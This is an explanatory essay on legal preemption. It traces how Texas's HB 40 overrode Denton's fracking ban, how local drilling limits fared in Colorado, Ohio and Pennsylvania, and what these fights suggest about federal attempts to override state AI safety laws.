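# What preemption fights over fracking, ride-hailing and city broadband predict for state and local AI rules

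## What preemption is and which government can override which

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. In the United States, federal law can override state and local law, and state law can override city and county rules.

In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking (cracking rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas) inside their city. About six months later, the Texas legislature cancelled the ban. More recently, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that make the companies building the most capable AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Congress is considering whether to cancel parts of those laws. Both disputes are about a larger government overriding a smaller one's rule, but they are legally quite different because Denton got its powers from Texas, while California did not get its powers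 from Congress.

### Washington over the states

The federal government's power to override state law comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" whatever a state's laws provide. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) trace the whole preemption doctrine to this clause in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress.

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause settles which law wins when federal and state law conflict, but it gives Congress no additional power to legislate. In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court set out two requirements for a valid override. Congress must be using a power that the Constitution grants it elsewhere (for most industries, the power to regulate interstate commerce), and its law must regulate private people or companies. Congress may not order a state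 legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one.

Lawyers call that last limit the anti-commandeering rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court adopted fairly late. In 1992 it struck down a federal provision that made states either take ownership of low-level radioactive waste or regulate it on Congress's instructions. In 1997 it struck down a requirement that state and local officers run background checks on handgun buyers. *Murphy* concerned a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting but didn't make sports betting a federal crime. New Jersey had repealed part of its betting ban anyway. The federal law's defenders argued that commandeering means ordering states to act, and that this law only prohibited them from acting. The Court called this distinction "empty". One of its reasons was accountability, since voters can't easily tell whom to blame when a state imposes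 a rule on Washington's orders.

The rule constrains Congress less than one might expect, because courts look past a statute's phrasing. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reads like an order to the states, forbidding them to enforce any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court treats it as ordinary preemption because it gives airlines a right.

Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that Congress could cancel state AI laws without replacing them, though Riggs thinks this would be a bad idea. If Congress can give airlines a right not to face certain kinds of state laws, it can give AI developers the same right without also regulating them. According to Riggs, the Supreme Court has never struck down an explicit override because it lacked accompanying federal rules. A moratorium on *new* state AI laws is harder to defend this way, because students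 in California might face a restriction that students in Montana don't, purely because California legislated first. It is odd to call that a federal right to do anything in particular. Riggs answers that the right is a right against a class of laws. The Constitution's protection of religious exercise works this way too, since Catholics must obey speed limits like everyone else but no state may single them out.

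An article in Just Security takes the other side on the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025. It argues that the moratorium's text regulated no private conduct, that there was no federal framework for AI, and that a right that exists only because states are forbidden to act is not enough to satisfy *Murphy*.

Riggs seems to have the stronger argument on drafting, since Congress could write that developers are immune from certain state laws. But the airline statute followed decades of federal airline regulation and left some federal constraints in place, which would give a judge some basis for treating the AI moratorium differently. No court has had to decide. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

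Congress can also empower a federal agency to displace state law through regulations, as the annotated Constitution's chapter on the *Supremacy Clause* notes. A presidential order with no statute behind it cannot displace state law. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, but the order itself did not cancel any state law. The administration followed it with a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, neither of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

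### States over their cities

Cities have no comparable protection against their own state. The anti-commandeering rule rests on the states' sovereignty, and cities aren't sovereign. In 1907 the Supreme Court described them as "political subdivisions of the state". The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *What is Home Rule?* quotes that passage alongside the older doctrine known as Dillon's Rule.

Dillon's Rule, which comes from an 1868 Iowa case, gives a city only the powers that the state expressly granted, those that necessarily follow from them, and those the city can't do without. Where there is fair doubt, courts decide against the city. In 1871 a Michigan judge, Thomas Cooley, held that cities have some inherent right to govern themselves, and courts in Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky and Texas followed him for a while. According to the National League of Cities, an association of city governments,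 the 1907 decision and another in 1923 settled the matter in favor of Dillon's Rule, and most states have applied some version of it.

States have corrected for this with home rule, a grant of power that lets cities or counties govern local matters without asking the legislature each time. Missouri was the first state to put such a grant in its constitution, in 1875. Ballotpedia's *Home rule* describes it as the reverse of Dillon's Rule, under which a city has a power unless state law expressly denies it.

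In a Dillon's Rule state, a city that wants to ban something must first find a grant of power, and the industry can sue on the ground that there isn't one. In a home-rule state, the city can act first, and the industry has to persuade the legislature to take the power away, which the legislature usually can do. Home rule therefore mostly shifts the burden of acting to the industry and gives the city some time with its rule in force. A few state constitutions go further and keep the legislature out of purely local matters, which leaves judges to decide what counts as local. Many state constitutions also restrict "special laws" aimed at a single city, so a legislature that objects to one town's rule may have to write a law that applies to all towns.

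Congress can also override a city directly. Adkins and colleagues describe two Supreme Court cases, one on pesticides (1991) and one on tow trucks (2002), in which a federal statute preserved the regulatory power of a "State" without mentioning cities. In both, the Court read "State" to include cities to which the state had delegated that power. Federal courts are similarly reluctant to interfere between a state and its cities unless Congress clearly calls for it, a requirement known as the clear-statement rule.

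### Express and implied overrides

Preemption is express when the legislature writes it into the statute, as Congress did for airline prices, and implied when a court infers it. Adkins and colleagues divide implied preemption into two kinds. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add rules of their own, as in nuclear safety. In conflict preemption, either nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts ask much the same questions when a company claims that state law has displaced a city ordinance.

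Judges are supposed to presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but a state can't count on this presumption. Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a federal law expressly overrides state law.

Legislatures often add a savings clause, a passage listing what the lower government may still regulate. The federal tow-truck law, for example, preserved states' authority over motor vehicle safety. These clauses don't always prevent preemption. Under the federal car-safety statute, meeting federal standards doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability under the common law, the judge-made rules behind most injury suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that this clause kept an injured driver's claims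 outside the statute's express preemption provision, but held that the claims were impliedly preempted because they conflicted with federal objectives.

### Floors, ceilings and empty space

Overrides differ in what rules, if any, they leave in place. Suppose a state limits factory noise to 60 decibels at the property line and one of its cities has a stricter limit of 50.

If the state's 60-decibel limit is a floor, it sets the minimum protection for residents. The city may protect them more but not less, so its stricter 50-decibel rule stands. If the state's limit is a ceiling, the city may not be stricter, so its rule is preempted and the 60-decibel limit applies everywhere. If the state sets no noise limit of its own and only forbids cities to set one, the city's rule is preempted and there is no noise limit.

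| The state's override | The city's 50-decibel rule | A factory at 55 decibels | A factory at 75 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 60 | Stands | Breaks the city's rule | Breaks both rules |
| Ceiling of 60 | Falls | Lawful | Breaks the state's rule |
| No replacement | Falls | Lawful | Lawful |

The 60-decibel limit is a replacement standard, the rule that the overriding government puts in place of the one it cancels. A factory at 55 decibels gains equally from this ceiling and from an override with no replacement standard. Neighbors of the factory at 75 decibels would be better off with the ceiling, because it would require the factory to reduce its noise.

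Real statutes take all three forms. Federal law on electronic money transfers is a floor because state laws that give consumers more protection remain in force. The Federal Meat Inspection Act is a ceiling because states may not add requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under the act, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. Under similar clauses in other statutes, the Court has let states keep rules that match the federal ones. The Airline Deregulation Act comes close to the third form because it was meant to leave fares and routes to the market. The 2025 AI moratorium would have gone further, replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing", according to the Institute for Law & AI. As the Center for American Progress (2025) stresses, a moratorium also differs from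 a permanent override because it pauses the lower government's power for a period and leaves existing laws on the books. In the noise example, the city's 50-decibel rule would take effect again when the pause ended.

The leading AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, shows how quickly one proposal can move between these forms. Its replacement standard includes published safety frameworks and annual independent audits for large developers. In July, Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, issued a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describing a clause close to a ceiling. It would bar states from putting new duties of that sort on AI developers, with a savings clause for matters such as the protection of minors and the states' own purchasing. In November, Trahan released a new summary in which the clause had become a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

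It is easy to tell which of two decibel limits is more protective, while it is much harder to tell whether a state law that requires faster incident reports but weaker audits protects people more than the federal law does. Someone would have to decide. In its law on home-purchase closings, Congress gave a similar decision to the federal consumer finance agency and barred it from overriding any state law it found more protective of consumers.

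### Where the AI fights fall

Most of the fights over fracking, ride-hailing and city-owned broadband were between a state and its cities, while the fight over AI safety laws is between the federal government and the states. A state legislature's easy win over a city is therefore weak evidence that Congress will win as easily over California.

State AI safety laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits. Trahan's July summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the FRONTIER Act targets.

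A local compute restriction is a city, county or utility rule that bans, pauses or sets conditions on data centers, the buildings that house the servers used to train and run AI models. Some of these rules pause construction, and others govern matters like noise, water or the price of power.

The older state-against-city fights are a much closer match for local compute restrictions than for state AI laws, because a state legislature can usually cancel a county's rule by an ordinary vote. Congress could try to cancel it too. California has no higher state legislature that could cancel SB 53, so a developer that wants the law overturned needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Center for American Progress expects that any new moratorium on state AI laws would need 60 votes in the Senate, because it would probably fall outside the budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill.

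## Texas overrides Denton's fracking ban

Denton is a university city of about 120,000 people northwest of Dallas. It sits on the Barnett Shale, the gas-bearing rock formation where companies first developed modern fracking. In November 2014, when the city had 277 gas wells inside its limits, voters approved a fracking ban that lasted seven months.

### Fracking and who owns the gas

To frack a well, a company drills down 2,000 to 8,000 feet, turns the drill sideways through the shale, and pumps in millions of gallons of water mixed with sand and chemicals. The pressure cracks the rock, the sand holds the cracks open, and gas flows out. According to the American Planning Association (2016), output can fall by two-thirds or more in the first few years, and companies can sometimes revive a well by fracking it again. Neighbors live with noise, bright lights and exhaust fumes, and one well can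 need about 1,000 truck trips. Spills can contaminate water, and disposing of wastewater underground can set off earthquakes.

In Texas, one person can own a house while somebody else owns the oil and gas beneath it. Texas courts treat the mineral owner's rights as dominant, so that owner may build roads and wells on the surface to reach the gas. Fry, Briggle and Kincaid (2015), in *Fracking and environmental (in)justice in a Texas city*, used appraisal records from 2002 to 2013 to identify who owned Denton's gas. The companies operating the wells held about 84 percent of its $405 million appraised value, and homeowners living in Denton held 1 percent. Apart from the operators, the largest owner was an Arizona developer of retirement communities. The second largest was the city government, which spent royalties on its airport, soccer fields and a water slide. One well had 177 houses within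 1,200 feet, but the nearest house whose owner had a share in the gas was 1,734 feet away.

These figures may be open to doubt because Briggle helped lead the campaign for the ban, but The Texas Tribune's *Dissecting Denton* (2014) also found very concentrated ownership, with energy companies and large corporations holding around 80 percent of the value. The evidence on health was thinner. Fry et al. cite studies from elsewhere that link living near wells to low birth weight and birth defects, but they knew of no peer-reviewed study of health effects in the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

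### From setbacks to a ban

Denton first tried to keep wells away from homes by requiring a setback, a minimum distance between a well and a building. It raised the setback in stages from the fire code's 100 feet to 1,200 feet by January 2013. This did little for people near existing sites, because Texas law generally holds a project to the rules in force when the company first applied for a permit. The fire department had issued some permits that let operators drill any number of wells, with no end date. Developers could also build houses close to existing wells.

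In late 2013 EagleRidge Energy drilled within about 250 feet of homes. The city sued, a judge refused a temporary order, and the city dropped the case within days. A residents' group then decided that a ban was the only remedy left. It collected about 1,871 signatures, three times what it needed. The council voted five to two against adopting the measure itself, which sent it to the voters.

The initiative, whose text is reproduced in Ballotpedia's *City of Denton Fracking Ban Initiative (November 2014)*, made fracking anywhere in the city a misdemeanor, with fines of up to $2,000 a day and no exemption for older sites. Companies could keep pumping from wells they had already fracked, but they couldn't frack them again. The measure passed by 14,932 votes to 10,541, or 58.6 percent. Its opponents had raised more than $700,000, over ten times what its supporters collected. Hart Energy, a trade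 publisher, found that Devon Energy, EnerVest and an ExxonMobil subsidiary had given $120,000 each. The Tribune's analysis found that the ban would have passed by 412 votes even without any voter under 30, which suggests that Denton's students weren't responsible for the result, contrary to what some industry officials said.

The Texas General Land Office, which manages the state's mineral holdings, filed suit the next morning, and the Texas Oil and Gas Association announced a separate suit the same day. Both argued that state law already preempted the ban. They also argued that the ban took mineral owners' property, because nobody could profitably produce gas from the Barnett Shale without fracking.

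Denton had a plausible defense of its ban. *Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2016), a student comment in the Houston Law Review, explains that Texas courts presume a home-rule city's ordinance valid unless the legislature has displaced it with "unmistakable clarity". No Texas statute clearly forbade local fracking bans, and one recognized home-rule cities' authority to regulate mineral development. Even if Denton had won, mineral owners might have sought tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

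### House Bill 40

The legislature acted before any court ruled. House Bill 40 passed the House 125 to 20 and the Senate 24 to 7, margins large enough for the law to take effect as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 18, 2015.

The Texas Municipal League, which represents more than 1,100 cities, warned that the original, harsher bill could eliminate drilling ordinances across the state. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the league softened its position after the committee added a savings clause and some protection for older ordinances. Denton's mayor and several other cities had testified against the bill, but these concessions reduced resistance from its best-organized opponent.

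The morning after the signing, Vantage Energy, a Colorado company, told Denton that it was preparing to frack (Heinkel-Wolfe, 2015, *Vantage to get back to fracking*). Vantage resumed fracking on June 1, and police arrested protesters at the site. Two weeks later, the Land Office and the oil association amended their lawsuits to rely on HB 40 and to also challenge Denton's separate moratorium on new drilling permits.

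The council repealed the ban early on June 17, by a vote of 6 to 1 according to CBS DFW's *Denton Leaders Repeal Voter-Approved Fracking Ban* (2015). Council members called it a "strategic repeal". They hoped to end the lawsuits before a judge could set a precedent that would weaken the city's remaining powers and make HB 40 harder to challenge, according to *Denton, Texas officials repeal fracking ban* (2015). The lawsuits ended that September, so HB 40 undid Denton's ban without a court ruling on whether the ban was legal or HB 40 was valid.

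### The four conditions for a local rule

HB 40 begins with a very broad override. Cities, counties and other local bodies may not ban, limit or otherwise regulate an "oil and gas operation", a term that covers any activity associated with finding, producing, processing or transporting oil and gas. The definition names fracking. Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 40* then makes an exception for cities, though not for counties, if a rule meets four conditions:

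1. It regulates only aboveground activity, such as traffic, lights, noise or emergency response. The list includes "reasonable setback requirements".
2. It is "commercially reasonable", meaning that a reasonably prudent operator could still "fully, effectively, and economically" produce and transport the oil and gas. The measure is a hypothetical competent company, so a firm can't defeat a rule by showing that its own finances are weak.
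3. It does not effectively prohibit an operation by a reasonably prudent operator.
4. No other state or federal law preempts it.

Older ordinances can meet the second condition more easily. If a rule has been in force for at least five years and has allowed the drilling at issue to continue, a court presumes it is commercially reasonable unless the company shows otherwise. The company can still sue and can still argue that the rule fails one of the other conditions, so the enacted text gives cities less protection than the safe harbor from lawsuits described in early press accounts.

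HB 40 created no new drilling standards to replace the local rules it overrode. It left drillers subject to the existing requirements of the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. The commission has no authority to enforce HB 40, so a company that objects to a city's rule has to go to court.

A total ban like Denton's clearly fails the first condition because fracking happens underground. In the Barnett Shale, a ban would also prevent economic production. Being in effect for five years wouldn't have protected it, because the presumption covers only the second condition and applies only where drilling has continued.

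If a city has instead required 500 feet between new wells and homes for ten years, and companies have kept drilling, its rule should survive. The rule governs the location of surface equipment, the statute mentions setbacks by name, and horizontal drilling lets a company reach gas under a house from a distance. *Expressly preempting certain local oil and gas regulations* (2015), a House Research Organization analysis for members of the Texas House, records opponents' objection during the debate that any setback fails the third condition because it prohibits operations inside the protected zone. A court would probably reject that reading for an ordinary setback, since it would make the words "reasonable setback requirements" meaningless.

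Very large setbacks are harder to judge. Dallas raised its minimum from 300 to 1,500 feet in 2013, and some critics called the new distance a de facto ban, according to NRDC's *Don't Mess With Dallas*. A 500-foot setback around one house covers about 18 acres, while a 1,500-foot setback covers about 162. In a built-up city, the larger areas may overlap so much that they leave nowhere to put a well. The outcome would depend on any remaining sites, how far a company could drill sideways from them, and what that would cost. The five-year presumption might not help the city, because if the setback stopped drilling, the city couldn't show that drilling had continued under it.

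Judges would also struggle to find a scientific benchmark for "reasonable". *Recent Developments in Regulating Fracking Activities* (Negro, 2016) reports that North Carolina's regulators compared the setbacks of 33 states and found little scientific justification for the distances.

### Was the override justified?

Mineral owners had the most at stake. One Denton rancher, whose family had held its 82 acres for seven generations, was paying for his mother's retirement with gas royalties. Supporters of HB 40 argued that a city shouldn't be able to make such property worthless through a local vote in which most voters owned no minerals. Opponents replied that owners can already claim compensation when a regulation effectively takes their property, so the courts could have handled claims over Denton's ban case by case. Supporters thought that protection was too uncertain. The supporters' argument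 is strongest against a total ban and gives much less reason to override rules that only make drilling quieter or move a well pad.

The second argument was uniformity. A horizontal well can cross a city boundary, and operators wanted to avoid conflicting technical rules. Governor Abbott warned of a "patchwork quilt" of regulations. But HB 40 lets each city write its own rules on noise, traffic and setbacks, and the Municipal League estimated that the law protected more than 80 percent of what most cities regulated. If so, the law delivered much less uniformity than its supporters promised.

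Expertise is a better justification for how HB 40 divides authority between the state and cities. Christi Craddick, who chaired the Railroad Commission, said of oil and gas, "I'm the expert", and added that Denton was not. Denton's mayor, Chris Watts, replied that the commission was no expert on Denton. State engineers probably know more than a city council about how to build a well safely, and the law leaves underground matters to them. It leaves truck traffic, which residents know more about, partly to cities.

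Opponents also doubted that the state would use its expertise. Some of its fines had been set 30 years earlier and had not kept up with inflation, and cities had filled gaps in the state's underground rules. The House analysis cites local requirements to bury saltwater pipelines deep enough to protect city infrastructure. HB 40 could cancel those requirements. Supporters responded that the commission should be properly funded, but HB 40 included no funding for it.

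A narrower bill by Senator Konni Burton, which would only have barred cities from banning fracking, never got a hearing. Hart Energy reported that Trammell S. Crow, a Republican who founded Earth Day Dallas, told legislators they were removing a bullet with a butcher knife when "a scalpel is the better tool".

### Oklahoma and Ohio

Oklahoma passed a similar law, Senate Bill 809, within weeks of HB 40. It bars local governments from banning oil and gas operations but allows reasonable local rules on road use, traffic, noise, odors, setbacks and fencing. Unlike the Texas law, it doesn't require that a company be able to produce "fully, effectively, and economically", so companies have one less ground for challenging a strict local rule. Oklahoma's exception for reasonable rules also covers counties.

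In Ohio, a court overrode local drilling rules. Munroe Falls, a small city near Akron, tried to stop Beck Energy from drilling a state-permitted well because the company hadn't complied with the city's own permit rules. In February 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the company, four to three. Ohio's constitution grants cities home rule, but their regulations must give way to conflicting general laws, and a state statute gave a state agency "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells. The decision concerned five particular ordinances, and the justice who cast the deciding vote wrote separately to stress that it didn't settle whether cities could use ordinary zoning to keep wells out of certain districts.

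The Ohio statute helps explain why the industry needed HB 40. The Texas plaintiffs had no comparable statute, and Texas courts required the legislature to make unmistakably clear that it intended to preempt local law, which HB 40 did.

### Texas after 2015

The Municipal League knew of about 60 cities whose rules limiting drilling or fracking were at risk, while a group of mayors and other city officials put the number at 300. Fort Worth, which had heavy drilling and an older ordinance, was the city most likely to benefit from the five-year presumption. Denton's 1,200-foot setback dated only from 2013, so it could not qualify until 2018. By the summer of 2015 Denton's council was rewriting the city's drilling ordinance, and the law firm Baker Donelson described a debate over the setback and the distance that developers must keep from existing wells.

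Companies later used HB 40 against much more modest rules. Flower Mound, a town near Denton, limited the hours for hauling wastewater away from gas wells. The operator EagleRidge asked the town to declare the limits preempted, and when the town refused, it persuaded a trial judge to block them. An appeals court threw out the judge's order in 2019, holding that he had no authority to issue it, according to Oil and Gas Law Digest's *Appellate Court Dissolves an Operator’s Injunction Against Town of Flower Mound*.

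Another case came from Port Arthur, on the Gulf Coast, where the city required a permit and a repair bond for overweight trucks on a residential street. A landowner with state approval to spread drilling waste on his property argued that HB 40 preempted the way the city enforced the rule. Lighter loads would have made his business unprofitable, but he had used other routes before, and one might still have worked despite a steep grade over a railroad track. The appeals court sent the case to trial to decide whether the city's enforcement was commercially reasonable and whether the landowner was a reasonably prudent operator.

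HB 40's supporters had promised a clear test that would reduce litigation. In Port Arthur, applying that test required a trial over the access roads to one property. Even TCJL, a business-backed legal reform group that had registered support for HB 40, thought the case could go either way and expected the line between valid and preempted local rules to become harder to identify as cities grow into drilling areas. The uncertainty probably hurts cities, since a small town may give up a defensible rule to avoid paying for a trial.

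The Texas legislature has since extended the approach beyond drilling. KTBB's *How Fort Worth sparked a movement to limit local control in Texas* (2024) reports that people on both sides regard HB 40 as the start of a long series of state overrides. The broadest, a 2023 law that opponents call the "Death Star", bars local ordinances across fields of state law including business, labor and agriculture, unless the state has authorized them. A Travis County judge declared it unconstitutional before it took effect, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in July 2025, according to The Texas Tribune's *Appeals court upholds Texas law limiting cities' enforcement of local ordinances* (2025).

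HB 40 left enforcement to companies, which had to bring their own lawsuits. In June 2026, some Republican members of the Texas House proposed giving the attorney general more power to sue cities and impose financial penalties (Fechter 2026, *Some Texas lawmakers want to beef up the ‘Death Star’ law*). Under that proposal, a city that kept an ordinance of doubtful legality would risk a penalty from the state as well as a lawsuit from a company.

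## Fracking limits that survived or came back in Colorado, Pennsylvania, New York and California

Denton's fracking ban lasted seven months, and Texas has since tightened its control over cities. Local limits in four other states eventually did better, but only after a case in each state's highest court. Local governments won in Pennsylvania and New York. They lost in Colorado and California, but both legislatures later changed the law in local governments' favor.

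### Longmont's ban and Fort Collins's pause

Longmont, a home-rule city north of Denver, adopted two sets of limits in 2012. In July its council restricted new wells in residential areas, kept wells back from streams, and required groundwater monitoring and the disclosure of fracking chemicals to first responders. In November its voters amended the city charter to ban fracking and the disposal of fracking waste. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, and the state's oil and gas commission fought both in court.

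The council's rules survived because of a political deal. In 2014 Jared Polis, then a congressman, was backing statewide ballot measures to restrict drilling, and Governor John Hickenlooper wanted them off the ballot. As part of the deal, Hickenlooper called on the commission to drop its lawsuit. That October the commission and the association ended the case and promised never to sue over the ordinance again, as the city announced in *Longmont Succeeds in Critical Oil and Gas Case* (2014).

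The voters' ban had no such protection. A trial judge declared it invalid in 2014 but left it in force during the appeal, so it lasted about three and a half years, until the Colorado Supreme Court struck it down in May 2016 in *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n*.

Colorado's constitution protects home-rule cities more strongly than most. On purely local matters, such as a city sales tax or a rule that city employees live in the city, a home-rule ordinance prevails over a conflicting state statute. If the state also has an interest, state law prevails wherever the two conflict. The court had to decide whether fracking was purely local. Gas pools don't follow city limits, so a ban inside Longmont could leave gas in the ground and change how much owners elsewhere received. It could also encourage other cities to pass bans, creating "a de facto statewide ban". But cities had long controlled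 land use through zoning. The court concluded that fracking was a matter of mixed state and local concern, so the ban could stand only if it didn't conflict with state law.

No state statute expressly barred local fracking rules. The court also refused to infer that the legislature had taken over the whole field, since legislators had disclaimed any effect on local land-use powers. The remaining ground was what Colorado courts call operational conflict, which invalidates a local rule that would "materially impede or destroy a state interest". The state's oil and gas act was meant to let each pool produce up to its maximum efficient rate, and the state oil and gas commission had written detailed rules on matters from chemical disclosure to waste pits. A company could obey all of those rules and still be unable to frack in Longmont. The court found that Longmont's ban made the state's rules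 "superfluous", so state law preempted it.

Judges apply this test almost entirely by comparing the state and local rules on paper. Longmont's allies wanted a trial on whether companies could frack safely there and whether the ban really stopped production, but the court held that neither question mattered. That makes the test quicker than HB 40's standard of commercial reasonableness, which sent the Port Arthur dispute to trial. Its weakness is that a judge must decide what the state's interest is. The sentence of the act that favored maximum production also called for protecting public health and the environment, and Longmont's voters could fairly say they were pursuing that part of the state's interest.

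The ruling left ordinary local regulation in place. The court rejected the industry's claim that only the commission could regulate the technical side of drilling, and most of Longmont's oil and gas rules stayed in force, according to the city's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont’s Fracking Restrictions*.

In November 2013, Fort Collins voters approved a milder measure, a five-year moratorium on fracking so that the city could study its effects on health and property values. The city argued that a temporary "time-out" was different from a ban, and cited an earlier Colorado case about a ten-month halt to new gambling development. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), decided on the same day. It reasoned that five years was far longer than ten months, and that the moratorium disrupted the status quo because companies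 frack virtually every well in Colorado. It also noted that state law capped certain county building moratoria at six months, and that a federal court had found even a one-year halt to condominium conversions in New Jersey preempted. The court expressly declined to say whether a much shorter fracking moratorium would survive. Both rulings were unanimous, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Colorado Supreme Court Lifts Local Fracking Bans*.

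Because Longmont couldn't require companies to stop drilling from within the city, in 2018 it offered two of them $3 million to do so. TOP Operating, a local company that had joined the association's lawsuit against the ban, would plug eight active wells and give up 11 future sites and 80 potential permits, according to the city's *City Council to Consider a “No Drilling Within City Limits” Agreement* (2018). The other company, Cub Creek Energy, would give up its drilling rights in the city if the state approved its plan to drill near a reservoir outside town. Council members approved the deal 6 to 1 and called it the best they could do under state law, according to KUNC's *Longmont Passes $3M Deal To End Surface Drilling In City* (2018).

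### Colorado gives the power back

After the 2016 rulings, opponents of drilling could get around the courts only by changing state law. Their campaign gained support after a gas well caused a house explosion in Firestone that killed two people in April 2017. Proposition 112, on the November 2018 ballot, would have required new wells to be at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools, parks, streams and other sensitive places. The minimum was then 500 feet from a home and 1,000 from a school. The protected zone around a house would have grown from 18 acres to about 450. The state's oil and gas commission estimated that the measure would put 85 percent of Colorado's nonfederal surface land off limits to new wells, The Colorado Sun reported.

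Voters rejected Proposition 112, 55.1 to 44.9 percent. Ballotpedia's *Colorado Proposition 112* reports that committees against the measure spent $31.35 million and committees for it spent $1.87 million. The Center for Public Integrity's *Colorado Prop. 112* reports that opponents raised $42.3 million and supporters $1.3 million. By either count, the industry's side had at least 16 times as much money, although a measure that would have closed most of the state's private land to drilling might have lost even with equal funding.

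The same election made Polis governor and gave Democrats both houses of the legislature. Five months later he signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 19-181* (2019), which undid much of the reasoning behind the 2016 rulings:

- The commission's mission had been to "foster" oil and gas production. The new law told it to "regulate" production in a way that protects health and the environment.
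- The Longmont court had worried that uneven drilling would waste gas. Under the new definition, leaving gas underground isn't waste if the commission finds it necessary for protecting health, safety or wildlife.
- Local governments gained explicit power to decide where wells go and to regulate noise, traffic, odor, emissions and other surface impacts "in a reasonable manner". They may inspect sites, fine companies for leaks and spills, and charge fees to cover the cost.
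- A section that appears in the Colorado Code as *No Land Use Preemption* (2022) lets local rules be "more protective or stricter than state requirements".

Colorado made its state rules a minimum that local governments can exceed. An article published by the Colorado Bar Association (2019) concluded that the legislature had overridden the court's holdings. Drillers kept some protection. A company that dislikes a local siting decision, or has waited 210 days for one, can ask for a review by technical experts, but the local government may ignore their report.

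The law didn't say whether a city could ban drilling. Joseph Salazar, the lawyer for the group that had campaigned for Longmont's ban, argued that legislators would have prohibited bans if they had meant to. The industry association replied that Polis and the bill's sponsors had repeatedly said the bill didn't allow bans. The word "reasonable" seems to favor the industry, since it's hard to describe a citywide prohibition as a reasonable way to regulate surface impacts. But a judge could no longer rely on a state interest in uniform rules, which had been a large part of the court's reasoning in 2016.

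Colorado's courts didn't decide whether the change in state law made Longmont's fracking ban valid. The group persuaded a Boulder County court to reopen the old lawsuit, but in December 2019 the court ruled that it shouldn't have done so, because a change in the statute wasn't an "extraordinary circumstance". The judge noted that the group could file a new suit, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado judge closes fracking ban case in Longmont* (2019). The 2016 judgment against the ban still stands, even though the statute it interpreted has changed. Reviving the ban would now make little practical difference, because the city has since announced the closing of its last two active oil and gas wells, which it credited to both regulations and legal agreements (*Last Two Active Oil and Gas Wells in Longmont*).

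Elsewhere in Colorado, the new law produced the patchwork that the industry warned about. Boulder moved to tighten rules that were already strict, while Weld County, where most of the state's oil comes from, set up its own department to speed up permits, as The Colorado Sun reported. This probably made the law easier for the industry to accept, since its most important county wanted the wells. State rules also became stricter. In 2020 the commission adopted a 2,000-foot setback from homes and schools, with exceptions, two years after voters rejected a 2,500-foot one.

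Opponents of local limits have since tried to put an override in Colorado's constitution, which legislators can't change by an ordinary vote. Amendment 82, on the November 2026 ballot, would have prevented state and local bans on natural gas appliances. With 86 percent of votes counted, 53.5 percent were against it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Colorado voters reject ‘right to natural gas’ in state constitution* (2026).

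### Pennsylvania's constitutional limit

Longmont's allies had also argued that the Colorado constitution's guarantee of inalienable rights, including the right to seek safety, barred the legislature from preempting the ban. They cited a case that Pennsylvania towns had won in 2013. The Colorado Supreme Court replied that under this reading the state could never preempt any local safety rule, and that the Pennsylvania case rested on a "relatively rare" kind of constitutional provision.

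The Pennsylvania dispute began with Act 13, which Governor Tom Corbett signed in February 2012. Several townships had used zoning to keep gas wells out of residential areas. Act 13 required every municipality to allow drilling in all zoning districts, including residential ones, subject to statewide setbacks. Towns that refused could lose their share of a new fee on gas wells. Act 13 went further than Texas's HB 40, which limits what a city may regulate, because it dictated what a town's zoning code had to permit.

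A group of municipalities sued, and in December 2013 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the uniform zoning requirement and other key parts of the act in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth*. The vote was four to two, but the justices in the majority didn't agree on the reason.

Chief Justice Ronald Castille and two colleagues relied on the state's Environmental Rights Amendment, which gives the people "a right to clean air, pure water" and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources for present and future generations. Castille reasoned that local governments share these duties, so the legislature couldn't order them to let heavy industry into places where it would do particular harm. He also objected that the act would leave some communities with much heavier burdens than others.

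Justice Max Baer supplied the fourth vote on a different ground, due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary government action. He reasoned that zoning protects homeowners by separating incompatible land uses, and that the statute removed this protection without adequate justification by allowing drilling in residential districts everywhere, regardless of local conditions. The two dissenters would have deferred to the legislature, which had given municipalities their zoning power.

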